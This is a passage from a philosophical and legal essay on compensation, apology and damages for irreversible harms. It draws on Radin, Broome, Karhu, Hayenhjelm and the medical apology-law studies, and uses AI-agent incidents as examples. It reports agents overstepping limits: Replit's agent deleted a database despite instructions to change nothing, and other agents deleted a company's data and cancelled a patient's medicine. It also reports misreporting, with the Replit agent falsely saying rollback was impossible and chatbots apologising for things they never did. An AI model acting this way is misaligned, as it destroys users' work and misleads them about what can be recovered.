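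Countries negotiating over climate change have similarly distinguished irreparable "losses" from repairable "damages". Page and Heyward accept that permanence matters, but mainly for deciding which harms to prevent first and how urgently to respond. The kind of response depends more on whether the victim has lost a means or an end. A temporary separation can also cause a permanent loss, as the father's did.

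### Losses that belong to a group

Madock's main concern is small island states, such as Tuvalu and Kiribati, which rising seas may make uninhabitable. Other writers have proposed giving the islanders a right to relocate, a passport that lets them settle in a country of their choice, or territory from a polluting state on which to govern themselves. All three would restore the rights of individuals, but only territory would also restore the right of a people to make its own laws, which no individual can hold alone. None would restore the place, with the graves and customs that tie its people to it.

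A software agent could cause a smaller loss of this kind. Suppose one clears an archive's storage and deletes the only recordings of a language's last fluent speakers. The archive could pay each of 500 descendants enough to leave them individually no worse off, and the community would still be unable to hear its language. Money for teaching the language from written notes would come closer to serving the purpose the recordings served. But the descendants who accept the settlement would also be accepting it for people not yet born, and it is unclear what entitles them to do that.

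### Nobody left to pay or be paid

Even a purely financial loss can go uncompensated if it is large enough. *The Demand for Insurance and Protection* (Cook and Graham, 1977) points out that fairly priced insurance depends on a large group of potential insurers whose total wealth stays the same whether or not the loss occurs. This is roughly true when one house burns down, but not when a disaster ruins the insurers along with everyone else. After such a disaster, the shop's $40,000 would be as hard to recover as the photographs. If the disaster also kills the victims and everyone who might have claimed on their behalf, no one is left to compensate.

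### Equivalence or recognition

Courts award money for many of these losses anyway. Radin (1993), in *Compensation and Commensurability*, asks what it means when someone who has lost an arm receives $100,000. One answer is that the money is equivalent to the arm, which puts the victim in much the same position as someone who had sold an arm for that price. In theory, the victim is equally content with the arm or the money.

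Radin prefers to see the payment as recognition that the victim had a right and that the wrongdoer violated it. Making the wrongdoer give up something important to the victim shows that the public takes the right seriously, and nobody has to believe that the money is worth as much as a lost arm. Money can serve this purpose because people care so much about it. Radin adds that when the wrongdoer is a business, money is the only important thing it can give up.

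On this second view, the owner of the photographs could reasonably accept $5,000 and still say that no sum would make up for them. The weakness of treating payment as recognition is that it doesn't determine how much to pay. A payment of $10 would be insulting, but it is hard to say why $5,000 would be better or worse than $8,000. Opponents of damages for pain and suffering have used this vagueness to argue for paying nothing, which led Radin to remark that defendants evidently save a lot of money when losses are considered incommensurable.

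Philosophers mean at least two things when they call values incommensurable, and Radin separates them. They may mean that not all values reduce to one thing we could add up, such as pleasure or money. Or they may mean that not everything people value can be ranked on a single scale from least to most valuable. A person can hold either view about some values and not others.

Money can compensate for a loss even when the value of what was lost cannot be reduced to money. The photographs' owner might think that pictures and money have nothing in common, yet prefer keeping the pictures to having $1,000, and prefer $1 million to keeping the pictures. Some sum in between should then be enough to compensate the owner. But if the pictures and money cannot be ranked against each other, there may be no such sum, in which case a court would be trying to estimate something that does not exist.

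### The price of a small risk

Economists reply that people trade safety for money every day. They take dangerous jobs for higher wages and drive on icy roads to avoid paying for a hotel. This seems to show that they can compare money with their lives.

The value of a statistical life is a figure based on trades like these. *Measuring the Monetary Value of Lifesaving Programs* gives the example of a programme that reduces the chance of death by one in ten thousand for each of 100,000 people, so that about ten fewer of them die. If each person would pay $1,000 for the reduction, together they would pay $100 million, or $10 million for each death avoided.

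This does not mean that any of them would agree to die for $10 million. Broome, in *The value of life in the social cost of carbon*, also warns against reading the figure as the amount of good done by saving a life. Rich people will pay more than poor people to avoid the same risk, although US agencies use the same figure for every American.

Radin questions whether we can infer from people's choices what price they put on something. In a case she adapts from the philosopher Joseph Raz, a man takes a job in a distant city that pays $100,000 more and gives up his spouse's companionship. Some philosophers, including James Griffin, would infer that he values that companionship at less than $100,000. Raz would not, because people in our culture do not think of such choices as trades. Radin agrees with Raz, but the law students she tried the case on were divided, and she has found no argument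 that changes anyone's mind.

Broome's objection in *Trying to Value a Life* works even if Griffin is right. The economist E. J. Mishan had proposed that when a government project will kill some unknown members of a population, its cost should be the total compensation people would accept for the added risk. That total is finite, even though no finite sum would compensate anyone who dies. Broome thinks the method takes unfair advantage of people's ignorance of who will die.

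He imagines that a computer has put the names of those who will die in a sealed box. If officials open it, the people named will refuse any sum and the project will fail the test. If they leave it shut, everyone will accept a modest payment and the project will pass, although the people named will still die. In another of his cases, each person's risk of death is one in ten million, which people may treat as no risk and accept for nothing. A country of fifty million could then kill five people at random and record the cost as zero.

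People who accept a fair payment for a risk, knowing the odds, do not seem to have been cheated merely because they turn out to be the unlucky ones. But this defence of the method depends on their having accepted the risk, and the patient in the medicine case was never asked. Even if the patient had accepted a discount for using the pharmacy's agent, it would have been payment for a small risk, and would not show that a cheque after the death could leave the patient no worse off.

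Even if a death has an infinite cost in money, it does not follow that a life is infinitely valuable, or that any project which causes a death is wrong. Broome compares measuring losses in money with measuring them in roses. Perhaps no number of roses would compensate someone for a day of rain, but that would not make a fine day infinitely valuable. Money is a poor measure of death in the same way that roses are a poor measure of large losses. A project that spares millions of people great suffering could be right even if it causes someone's death.

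Broome thinks the price people put on a risk is worthless as a measure of the deaths that follow. But governments still have to decide how much to spend on preventing deaths, and if they drop this price without replacing it, they may count those deaths as nothing. In January, Zhang (2026) reported in *EPA Will No Longer Consider Lives Saved in Pollution Rules* that the US Environmental Protection Agency would consider only the cost to business. A rough price for risk seems better than leaving deaths out, as long as nobody mistakes it for compensation.

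### What the owner of the photographs would insure for

Cook and Graham modeled goods that have no market equivalent, such as family snapshots. Their model compares how much wellbeing a given amount of wealth produces when the owner still has the good and when it is gone.

Suppose the owner's wellbeing is the square root of their wealth in dollars, plus 20 while the photographs exist. With $10,000, their wellbeing is 120 with the photographs and 100 without them. To get back to 120 without the photographs, the owner needs total wealth of $14,400, because the square root of 14,400 is 120. Full compensation is therefore $4,400.

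The owner would pay at most $3,600 to prevent a loss that was otherwise certain. That would leave $6,400 and the photographs, for a wellbeing of 80 + 20 = 100, the same as losing the photographs and keeping all the money. Cook and Graham call the $3,600 the ransom. It is less than full compensation because the owner pays it out of existing wealth, and each dollar matters more as wealth falls.

Surprisingly, the model implies that the owner can be better off without insurance, even at a fair price. Suppose there is a 10% chance of losing the photographs. A fairly priced policy, with nothing added for the insurer's costs or profit, would charge $440 to pay out $4,400. The owner's expected wellbeing is 0.9 × 120 + 0.1 × 100 = 118 without the policy and about 117.8 with it.

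Insurance moves money from the case where nothing goes wrong to the case where something does. That helps only if an extra dollar is worth more when the loss happens than when it doesn't. In this example, an extra dollar adds about 1/200 of a point whether or not the photographs are lost, because losing them leaves the owner's wealth unchanged. Moving the first few dollars therefore gains nothing, and moving more does harm, so the best amount of cover is zero.

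The owner would also lose 20 points from a theft of $3,600 in cash. But the theft would leave the owner with $6,400, and at that level an extra dollar adds about 1/160 of a point. The owner would want full insurance against the theft and none against the loss of the photographs, although the two are equally bad. Cook and Graham give another example. A household would insure the life of each member for the income that person brings in, plus the cost of a funeral, so it would have no financial reason to insure a dependent child for more than the funeral.

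The model also gives a value for deciding how much to spend on prevention. Reducing the chance of loss by one percentage point adds 0.2 to expected wellbeing, which is worth about $40 to the owner. At that rate, the full 100 percentage points are worth about $4,000.

| What the sum is for | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fairly priced insurance the owner would choose | $0 |
| The most the owner would pay to prevent a certain loss | $3,600 |
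| Value for deciding how much to spend on small reductions in risk | $4,000 |
| Full compensation after the loss | $4,400 |

Other assumptions would change the numbers, but Cook and Graham show that the order stays the same for any irreplaceable thing that people would pay more to keep as they become richer. They think most irreplaceable things fit this description.

When a court has to choose a single figure, full compensation is a much smaller mistake than the amount the owner would have insured for. If a storage company owes $4,400 in full compensation whenever its agent deletes someone's only photographs, it has a reason to spend up to $44 on reducing the risk by one percentage point, while the reduction is worth $40 to the owner. Cook and Graham conclude that full compensation makes the incentive to take care too strong. In this example it is only 10% too strong, and the error would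 disappear if a few victims never traced their loss to the company. The owner would not have insured the photographs at all, so under the other measure the company would owe nothing and have no financial reason to be careful.

One option is to separate what the wrongdoer pays from what the victim receives. Radin notes that if the only purpose of damages is deterrence, whether the victim should get them is a separate question. A regulator could fine the company $4,000 and give the owner a different sum, or nothing.

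The case for giving the owner nothing is strongest when the owner is the company's own customer, because customers would probably pay for the promised compensation through higher prices, and this customer would not have bought that coverage separately. The case is much weaker for a stranger, because choosing not to insure something does not mean agreeing that other people may destroy it without paying.

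Radin also doubts the conclusion economists draw when people don't buy insurance. People may refuse to insure against their own pain because they do not want to think of it as something money can make up for. The same could be true of the photographs. Cook and Graham's model cannot represent that refusal well, because giving the photographs a value of 20 already puts them on the same scale as money.

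### When no sum is enough

A square root grows without limit, so in the example above some sum always makes up for the loss. But there may be a limit to how much wellbeing money can provide. Suppose wealth W gives the owner 100 × W / (W + 10,000) points, which approaches but never reaches 100.

An owner with $10,000 gets 50 points from money. If the photographs add 20 points, the owner needs another $13,333 to return to 70 after losing them. If they add 45, the owner needs another $180,000. If they add 50 or more, no sum is enough, because money alone can never provide 100 points.

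Being richer can make a loss harder to compensate. An owner with $40,000 gets 80 points from money, and photographs worth another 20 bring the total to 100. If the photographs were lost, no payment could restore that total. Yet this owner would pay no more than $25,000 to save them. Cook and Graham treat the compensation required in such cases as infinite. They also cite Mishan's observation that a destitute man might accept death in return for money that would save his family from starving, though hardly anyone in better circumstances would.

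Full compensation may be more than a wrongdoer should have to pay, even when the sum is finite. Karhu, in *Proportionality in the Liability to Compensate*, imagines that he has carelessly broken your mailbox and can pay for the repair only by selling a kidney. Few people would say that he must. But if repairing some damage costs $1,000 and sending the money costs another $100, the wrongdoer should pay the full $1,100. So a wrongdoer may have to give up somewhat more than the victim gets back, but only up to a limit. If paying $180,000 would ruin the person who carelessly destroyed the photographs, the owner may have to accept less than full compensation.

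### Smilansky's paradox

If wrongdoers owe only what can compensate their victims, they may owe less for doing something worse. The philosopher Saul Smilansky described this problem in *A difficulty concerning compensation* (2013). At first, the compensation owed increases with the harm. But beyond some point the victim can benefit less from compensation, so the wrongdoer owes less, and may owe none if the harm is great enough. Smilansky calls this morally absurd but thinks it is true.

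In Karhu's example, Jones wrongfully breaks Smith's finger and has to pay for his medical bills, lost wages and pain. If Jones had killed Smith instead, nobody could compensate Smith, and since no one has a duty to do the impossible, Jones would have no duty to compensate him. Jones might still owe something to Smith's family or face punishment by the state. But Smith may have had no family, and the duty to accept punishment has a different basis, so neither removes the problem that Jones would owe Smith compensation for breaking his finger but not for killing him.

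The same problem arises when the victim survives. If Wright disables Edwards for a year, full compensation may be possible but very expensive. If Wright paralyses Edwards for life, more money may soon stop helping him, and Wright could then owe Edwards less compensation than he would for the lesser injury.

Karhu answers that a wrongdoer's duties need not all be owed to the victim. Someone who wrongfully harms another person also acquires a duty to promote the general good, in proportion to the part of the harm that nobody can compensate. By the general good he means whatever makes the world better overall, including more wellbeing and less suffering for anyone. Jones would then have a heavier duty after killing Smith than after breaking his finger. Most people would not think morality requires them to spend several years volunteering abroad, but Karhu suggests that such a requirement is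 much easier to believe in for a man who has killed someone.

He considers whether the remaining duty might be to suffer or to repent, but neither fits well. If Jones volunteered and turned out to enjoy it, we would not say he had failed in his duty. And a racist killer who feels no remorse may be unable to repent, in which case only killers capable of regret would have the duty.

A duty to help others because one has harmed someone else seems to treat people as interchangeable. Karhu replies that a wrongful harm makes the victim worse off, which gives the victim a claim to compensation, and also makes the world worse, which creates a separate duty to restore the value that the wrongdoer removed. Compensating the victim in full satisfies both. If full compensation is impossible, part of the duty to the world remains. This also explains why Jones cannot break Smith's finger and give the compensation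 to charity, since the donation would not meet Smith's own claim.

The argument depends on the idea that one state of the world can be better than another overall, not just better for someone. Some philosophers reject that idea, and Karhu accepts that his argument will not persuade them. The argument also applies only to wrongful harm, so it has little bearing on a company whose AI agent kills someone through a fault that no reasonable precaution would have caught.

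A more practical objection is that fulfilling the duty may cost too little. By some estimates, a donation of a few thousand pounds can save a life in a very poor country, so a rich murderer could apparently make amends with a sum he would hardly notice. Karhu replies that this is possible only because wealth is so unequally distributed, and that ordinary compensation is also easier for the rich to pay.

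Both points are fair, but they do not completely remove the paradox. Smilansky was troubled that a wrongdoer's burden could become lighter as the harm grew. Karhu requires the wrongdoer to do more good when the harm is greater, but doing more good does not necessarily cost more. If Smith's broken finger costs Jones £8,000 in wages and medical bills, and £5,000 is enough to save a life elsewhere, killing Smith could still be cheaper for Jones. To remove the paradox completely, the duty would have to depend on how much the wrongdoer gives up as well as how much good they do.

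A wrongdoer with limited money may also have to choose between compensating a living victim and doing more good for strangers. Karhu thinks the victim's claim has some priority, though other duties can outweigh it. He suggests this may be because wrongdoers should restore value in a way that addresses how they removed it. If so, the same principle might guide a wrongdoer whose victim is dead. For example, the pharmacy whose agent cancelled the patient's medicine would do better to pay for safer deliveries than to give the same money to a museum.

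## Whether an apology can repair what money leaves

In an example from Hayenhjelm, Olsson steals Anderson's bicycle and later buys him a new one that is just as good. The new bicycle makes up for the loss but not for the wrong Olsson did by stealing. If Anderson had lost the old bicycle in a flood, he would have been equally short of a bicycle, but nobody would have wronged him. If Olsson owes only a bicycle, we are treating the theft as if it were a flood.

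### Gaus on harms and wrongs

In Chapman's edited volume, the philosopher Gerald Gaus argues that payment can compensate for harms but cannot right wrongs. He starts with a rival view, that rights are only tools for promoting their owner's interests. On that view, a victim whose interests ended up no worse would have no remaining complaint.

Gaus's counterexample is a colleague who keeps coming to your house at night, although you have made it clear that you don't want visitors. One evening she barges in while you are tutoring a hopeless philosophy student as a favour, and you are relieved that the lesson is over. She has done you no harm, so there is nothing to compensate, but you can still resent what she did. You could resent it even if she were moving to Australia tomorrow, so the resentment isn't just worry about the next visit. Gaus thinks you resent her for replacing your decision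 with her own in a way she could not justify to you.

He makes an exception for justified infringements, such as the hiker's break-in at the cabin during a blizzard. Even the owner can see why people should be allowed to do this in an emergency, so the hiker shows no disrespect and needs only to pay for the damage. A vandal who broke the same window would owe the same sum, but paying it would not make up for his disrespect toward the owner.

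If a company took every reasonable precaution and its AI agent failed in a way nobody could have foreseen, payment may be all it owes. But if the company left out a confirmation step to save money, the customer can accept full payment and still have grounds for complaint.

### Compensation that expresses regret

Hayenhjelm agrees that an ordinary payment does not repair the wrong, but she thinks another kind of payment can. Following the philosopher Jean Hampton, she holds that a wrongful act expresses the view that the victim is someone others may treat this way, and that a later act can retract it. She calls compensation apologetic when the wrongdoer offers it out of regret and a wish to put things right.

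She compares two cases. The Bullingdon Club, a student dining club, was notorious for wrecking restaurants after its dinners and paying generously for the damage. In the other case, a child breaks an antique gramophone while playing with it against the rules, and offers the owner their entire seashell collection. The restaurants recover all their costs, while the gramophone's owner recovers almost nothing. Yet the child's offer expresses regret in a way the club's payments did not, even if its members also said sorry, because they kept wrecking restaurants.

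Hayenhjelm, borrowing a list from Kathleen Gill, says apologetic compensation must convey that the incident happened and was inappropriate, and that the speaker was responsible for it, regrets it, and intends not to do it again. Hayenhjelm thinks anyone who gives compensation admits the incident and some responsibility for it. That seems too strong, since companies often settle claims while denying liability.

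She suggests three things that could make the regret believable: the generosity of the offer, the effort behind it, and an understanding of the loss as the victim sees it. It is hard for a company to show regret through generosity. The child's offer is convincing partly because the child could not make it twice, but a company with thousands of customers cannot give everything it has to the first one it harms. If the company is already insured, the payment may cost it nothing extra.

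A company can show effort and understanding in more practical ways. In the photographs case, it could send $5,000 the same afternoon. But if an employee asked which pictures had mattered most and spent a week tracing relatives who might have other photographs, the owner would have better evidence that the company understood the loss.

Hayenhjelm's test is whether an informed person would find the act worthy of forgiveness. It doesn't depend on whether the victim actually forgives, because some people forgive nothing and others forgive too easily. The wrongdoer can pass the test without repairing the whole harm, which is an advantage when the harm is irreparable. But righting the wrong in this way may leave a large financial loss uncompensated, and a shop that has lost $40,000 needs money as well as an apology.

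The bully who pays in full each time fails her test, as does the dining club. The test is awkward for a company whose agents carry out millions of tasks, because it cannot honestly promise that none of them will delete the wrong thing again. It can promise to remove the cause of a particular accident, but if the same cause produces a second one, the company's earlier apology will look like the club's.

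Hayenhjelm largely accepts the objection that any repair here comes from the regret and none from the compensation. But she thinks words alone can be too easy to offer, so the regret has to be shown through an act. Her disagreement with Gaus is therefore narrower than it first appears, because neither thinks money is enough by itself. Bennett (2026), in *The relevance of apology to reparations for historical injustice*, similarly argues that apology is an essential part of corrective justice.

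### What a full apology requires, and who can give one

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Nick Smith's account of apology as the most systematic and the strictest. Smith calls the weightiest kind a categorical apology and gives it twelve features, which Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, summarise. The person apologising:

- acknowledges the facts
- accepts responsibility
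- has the standing to accept it, and isn't a third party
- acknowledges each harm, without hiding a large one behind a small one
- identifies the moral principles that make the harms wrong
- shares those principles with the victim
- treats the victim as a moral agent
- regrets the act unconditionally
- addresses the victim, not just an audience
- commits to reform and redress
- is sincere
- feels appropriate emotions, such as sorrow and guilt

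Smith means this as an ideal for measuring apologies, so one that lacks some of the features may still be genuine.

The table applies the main elements to an agent that has deleted a customer's data. The deploying company put the agent to work and the developer made the model it runs on, though sometimes one business does both.

| Element | The agent | The deploying company | The developer |
|---|---|---|---|
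| Acknowledging the facts | Can report the commands in its log, but may invent the rest | Can check logs, permissions and backups | Can investigate why the model acted as it did |
| Accepting blame | Can produce the words, but nobody can hold it to them | Can answer for the access and safeguards it chose | Can answer for faults in the model |
| Regret | Probably has no feeling behind the words | Has staff who can feel and express it | Has staff who can feel and express it |
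| Reform | Usually cannot change its own training or permissions | Can restrict access or require confirmation | Can retrain the model for every user |
| Redress | Owns nothing | Can pay, and can sometimes restore the data | Can pay, though contracts may limit what it owes |

A company has no feelings either, so a lack of feeling cannot be the only reason to doubt the agent's apology. The larger differences concern blame, reform and redress. A company has assets, can change how it works, and has customers who can hold it to its promises.

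A full apology may have to come from several businesses. PocketOS chose its agent, Railway designed the deletion command and Anthropic trained the model. Each could honestly apologise only for its own part, and each would have some reason to emphasise the parts the others played.

### Can an agent accept blame or commit to reform?

Magnus and colleagues argue that chatbots cannot apologise, except in the sense that a recording apologises to callers on hold. One of their arguments is that an apology, like an umpire's call, is an act performed by speaking, and it works only if the speaker has the right standing and attitudes. Some philosophers, including Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne, think that language models probably have states somewhat like beliefs. Magnus and colleagues doubt this, but reply that such states would not be enough, because an apology also requires beliefs about oneself. They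 argue that a chatbot produces the word "I" only because it is so common in the training text.

They also consider whether users could treat the output as an apology by a kind of pretence. People already do something similar when they treat a chatbot's factual statements as testimony without believing that anyone is testifying, just as they can use "Orion's belt" to point out stars without believing in the hunter. That pretence is useful because people learn about the world from it, but if they pretend that the chatbot is sorry, they learn only about an imaginary speaker.

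Chatbots will also apologise without establishing what, if anything, they did wrong. In October 2024, a user told Microsoft's Copilot that one of its earlier answers had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry and asked what the topic had been. AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* shows ChatGPT apologising for recommending a giraffe as chief executive, which it had never done. An agent that can read its own command log can check a user's complaint against it, but the complaint alone may still prompt an apology.

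Magnus and colleagues know of no scholar who defends the view that chatbots can give authentic apologies. The best argument for that view probably starts from reform. An agent whose memory lasts between sessions could record a rule to ask before deleting a database. If it then followed the rule reliably, the victim would have much of what a promise is meant to provide. We also accept apologies from people without being able to verify their remorse.

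This argument has some force, and Magnus and colleagues concede that a better chatbot might credibly signal that it will avoid similar errors. But a rule in a memory file is just another written instruction, and Replit's agent had already ignored Jason Lemkin's instructions to change nothing. A company can make a stronger commitment by removing the agent's permission to delete. Even an agent that kept its rule perfectly would not have accepted blame, because it would have no way to answer for breaking it.

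*On the moral permissibility of robot apologies* (Kureha, 2023) gives arguments for and against making machines apologise, which is a separate question from whether they can. In 2016, after its chatbot Tay posted hate speech, Microsoft apologised and admitted that it had not tested Tay enough against abuse. If Tay had apologised instead, people might have blamed the chatbot and overlooked the inadequate testing. A machine's apology can also create false trust. A robot that injures a child and promises to do better may regain the child's trust even though nobody has repaired it. Kureha considers having the robot report every error to its developers automatically, but points out that the listener still could not tell whether anyone had fixed the problem.

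Some faults are small enough that an AI's own apology will do. Erica, a Japanese android, says sorry when it fails to catch a sentence, and nobody needs its engineers to express remorse. People also apologise for things that are not their fault, and some businesses in Japan supply people to apologise on a client's behalf. Kureha concludes that whether an AI's apology is enough depends on the case, especially on how serious the wrongdoing was. By that standard, an agent may say sorry for misreading a file name, but the company should still apologise if the agent destroys the file.

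A company might also have a model draft the apology that its chief executive signs. *Co-authoring Apologies with ChatGPT Can Support Relationships but not Second-Person Authenticity* (Battisti, 2025) discusses using ChatGPT to help apologise to a partner. Battisti thinks such an apology may help the relationship but cannot be fully authentic. Authenticity probably matters less between a company and its customer, who mainly needs the company to do what the apology promises.

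### What the agents and the companies said

In its confession, Replit's agent called the deletion a catastrophic failure on its part, wrote that it had panicked, and said it had destroyed months of work. But it also wrongly said that a rollback was impossible, and if Lemkin had believed it, he would have given up data he could recover. At that moment, an accurate account mattered more to him than an acceptance of blame.

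Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, expressed less remorse but took more practical steps. He offered a refund and announced that Replit had begun to separate development databases from live ones automatically. He also acknowledged what had happened and had the standing to answer for it, but his response could not return the lost hours.

Jer Crane published a confession from PocketOS's agent, but only Railway could find out whether a copy of his data survived. By Smith's standard, Railway did well on redress and reform, since it recovered the data and made later deletions reversible for a time, but it accepted only part of the blame. Its chief executive suggested the customer was responsible by referring to "granted" permissions, though an employee conceded a weakness in the set-up process. For a full apology, Railway would also have to address the earlier customer it had told that a deletion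 was permanent.

Crane was a victim, but he was also responsible to his own customers, the car rental firms. Whatever he said to them, he spent a Saturday helping them rebuild their bookings, which is the kind of effort Hayenhjelm thinks can express regret.

### Apologies after medical errors

Some of the best evidence on apologies for irreversible harm comes from American medicine. Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia have passed apology laws, which stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in a malpractice trial. Legislators assumed that patients who received an apology would be less likely to sue and more willing to settle.

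In *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019) tested that assumption with claims data from a large malpractice insurer. The data covered 90% of the providers in one specialty, which included both surgeons and nonsurgeons (Commins, *Apology Not Accepted*, 2019). For surgeons, apology laws did not change the number of claims or the share that went to court. For nonsurgeons, the laws increased both the probability of a lawsuit and the average payment.

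The researchers' explanation, quoted by Advisory Board (2019), is that an apology may alert a patient to an error. The patient cannot use the apology in court but can look for other evidence. This would fit the difference between the two groups if surgical errors are harder to miss. Van Horn said more bluntly in Claims Journal (2019) that "people sue for money".

Ho and Liu reached a more favourable result, according to the review *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*: payments to patients were $32,342, or 13%, lower in states with apology laws. But their data came from the National Practitioner Data Bank, which records only cases that ended in a payment, so it cannot show whether fewer patients made claims. The law firm BLG (2019) notes a similar gap in two early studies, which had mixed results. McMichael and colleagues had fuller data on the number of claims,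 though only from one insurer and one specialty.

These findings count against the hope that an apology will take the place of money, but they do not show that apologies are worthless to patients. The studies compare states with and without an apology law, and such a law does not determine how many doctors apologise or how well they do it. A lawsuit also does not necessarily mean that an apology failed. A patient who learns of an error from the doctor's apology and then wins compensation has received both the apology and the money that the doctor owed.

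*A closer look at the role of apology in error disclosure* (2025) cites a survey of 1,500 members of US health plans, in which 98.8% wanted to be told about a medical error as soon as anyone discovered it.

Some hospitals combine disclosure, apology and payment in a communication and resolution program. According to *Communication and resolution programs expose hard-to-hear truths* (2025), the hospital commits to telling every injured patient honestly what happened. If inappropriate care caused the harm, it also apologises and offers fair compensation. If the care was reasonable, the patient still gets a compassionate explanation. In both cases the hospital uses what it learns to improve. For a patient harmed by poor care, these commitments come close to Smith's main elements.

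The results for hospital programmes look better than those for apology laws alone. *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims*, a 2024 review, found five relevant studies. Three reported fewer claims, lower costs and faster handling, while a fourth had unclear results on all three measures. The fifth reported fewer complaints and more satisfied patients. However, the review counted apology laws in the same category, so some of this evidence may come from those laws rather than from hospital programmes.

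Hospitals that choose to be open about their errors may also differ from the rest. David Mayer of the MedStar hospital group, in the *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination and Implementation* (2017), wrote that the evidence came from academic health centres and that such programmes were still uncommon. McMichael and colleagues suggest that the programmes do better because they train doctors in when and how to apologise. An apology from a doctor who cannot explain the error may make the patient angrier. This explanation is plausible, but the programmes also pay people promptly, and the results don't show how much the apology contributes.

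Benjamin and Gallagher (2026), in *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency*, write that after 25 years hospitals still do not reliably disclose harm honestly. People minimise what happened and hope it will pass without consequences. Most harm arises when a team runs into a failure of the system, rather than from one person's actions. Companies that run AI agents face the same difficulty, so they too should investigate before deciding who apologises for what.

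### What users want from a chatbot's apology

Experiments on apologies by AI systems mostly measure which wording people prefer. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake and a fictional user, Alice, noticed it. The chatbot had suggested nursing or teaching to her because of her sex, invented a research paper, or given the wrong time for a booking. Participants then chose between two apologies. Rote apologies said only "I'm sorry", explanatory ones gave the cause of the mistake, and empathic ones focused on its effect on Alice.

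| Mistake | Order of preference | How clear the preference was |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong booking time | Explanatory, empathic, rote | All differences significant |
| Sex bias | Empathic, explanatory, rote | Empathic clearly ahead; no significant difference between the others |
| Invented paper | Explanatory, empathic, rote | No significant differences |

Across all three mistakes, people preferred explanatory apologies and liked rote ones least. About half of those who chose an explanatory apology said they valued the explanation. But 12% of those who rejected one said it made excuses or shifted the blame. In the bias case, the chatbot had attributed its suggestion to stereotypes in its training data, and some participants took this explanation as a justification.

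Few participants thought the chatbot itself was responsible. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated its control over and responsibility for its actions at 2.5 on average. When they explained their ratings, 39% described chatbots as mere code and 31% pointed to the people who make and use them. So people can prefer one machine apology to another without believing that the machine accepts blame, perhaps because they find an explanation useful.

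The experiment offers little evidence about irreversible harm because the researchers deliberately excluded it. They used only mistakes that the chatbot could correct within the conversation, and every conversation ended with Alice thanking it. They also cite earlier research in which an apology with an explanation did more for trust than compensation alone, while compensation produced more immediate satisfaction. But trust in a service is only part of what someone needs after a permanent loss.

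### When the wrongdoer will not apologise

A victim cannot force anyone to feel regret, but a court can declare that the defendant wronged the victim. *Treating Wrongs as Wrongs* (Hershovitz, 2017) argues that this declaration matters apart from any money that follows. It discusses *Alcorn v. Mitchell* (1872), an Illinois case in which Alcorn, a wealthy man, lost a lawsuit against Mitchell and spat in his face just after the court adjourned. The crowd urged Mitchell to kill Alcorn, but Mitchell sued him instead. Mitchell had no medical bills or lost wages, yet the trial court awarded him $1,000, which Hershovitz equates to about $255,000 in 2012.

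Hershovitz thinks that Alcorn's spitting on Mitchell conveyed that Alcorn was above him, and that Mitchell needed an answer to that insult. The judgment gave him a public answer, whether or not Alcorn was sorry. This is close to Radin's idea of payment as recognition, but Hershovitz gives more weight to the finding that comes before the payment.

Such a finding does not have to condemn anyone. Courts sometimes hold people liable even when they behaved reasonably, and Hershovitz argues that an excusable violation of a right is still a wrong. The victim of an AI agent could therefore obtain a public statement that the company had wronged them, even if they cannot show that anyone there meant harm. But a judgment cannot make anyone feel remorse, and one that only awards money does not require the company to change how its agents work.

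## Damages and what courts can award

When a lawsuit over an irreversible action succeeds, the court usually orders the defendant to pay damages, a sum of money meant to make up for the wrong. Judges in common-law countries such as England and the United States mostly start from the rule that damages should put the injured party in the position they would have been in if the wrong had not happened, which the House of Lords stated in Livingstone v Rawyards Coal Co (1880).

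### The make-whole rule

In *Livingstone v Rawyards Coal Co* (1880), a mining company had mistakenly taken coal from under someone else's land and could not put it back. Lord Blackburn held that damages should be the sum that puts the injured party in the position he would have been in without the wrong. Lawyers call this making the victim whole.

The Lords awarded the owner £171 7s 6d for the coal and £200 to repair the surface. According to Casemine, the first sum was the royalty that an owner could reasonably have insisted on. The Lords awarded it even though the plot was too small for the owner to have mined the coal himself, so one could argue that losing it had cost him nothing. The royalty resembles what Nozick called market compensation, since the court estimated the price of a bargain that the two sides never made.

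*Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) concerned a chatbot error that money could fully remedy. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the lower bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline did not give that discount after travel, and it refused to pay him the difference. It argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 for the difference in fare and C$161.14 in interest and fees.

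Moffatt could not undo the flight, but he had wanted to take it, so the chatbot's mistake cost him only money. He recovered the money, but not the time he had spent arguing.

Money cannot restore some losses, such as a leg. In a 1922 case, quoted in a judgment on the legal database Indian Kanoon, Lord Dunedin asked whether anyone in his senses could say that damages for a lost leg had restored its owner. He thought damages should make good the loss "so far as money can do so". A court can therefore apply the rule correctly and still leave the victim much worse off.

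### Payment as the nearest way to keep the duty

*As if it had never happened* (Ripstein, 2007) defends the rule that damages should make an injured person whole. Ripstein argues that private rights entitle people to have certain means, such as their property, under their own control. Victims keep their right to those means even after a wrongdoer destroys them. Damages give the means back, which makes it as if the wrong had never happened, even though the victim still suffered. The rule may seem to imply that injuring people and paying them is as good as leaving them alone, but on this view the payment repairs a breach of the victim's right and doesn't give anyone permission to commit one.

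The legal philosopher John Gardner reached a similar view by considering why people have duties. Suppose a mother promises to take her children to the beach on Saturday but has to work. Her reasons for taking them still apply on Sunday, so she should take them then or do the next best thing. Gardner thought the duty to pay damages arises in the same way. The reasons for the original duty outlast the breach, and paying is often the nearest remaining way to act on them. Legal theorists call this the continuity thesis.

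The thesis fits the records case well, since $40,000 still provides the income the shop needed its records for. For the photographs, searching for other pictures would come closer to fulfilling the original duty than a cheque would, but courts do not normally order such a search. In the medicine case, the main reason for the duty was to protect the patient's life, and nothing the pharmacy does now can do that.

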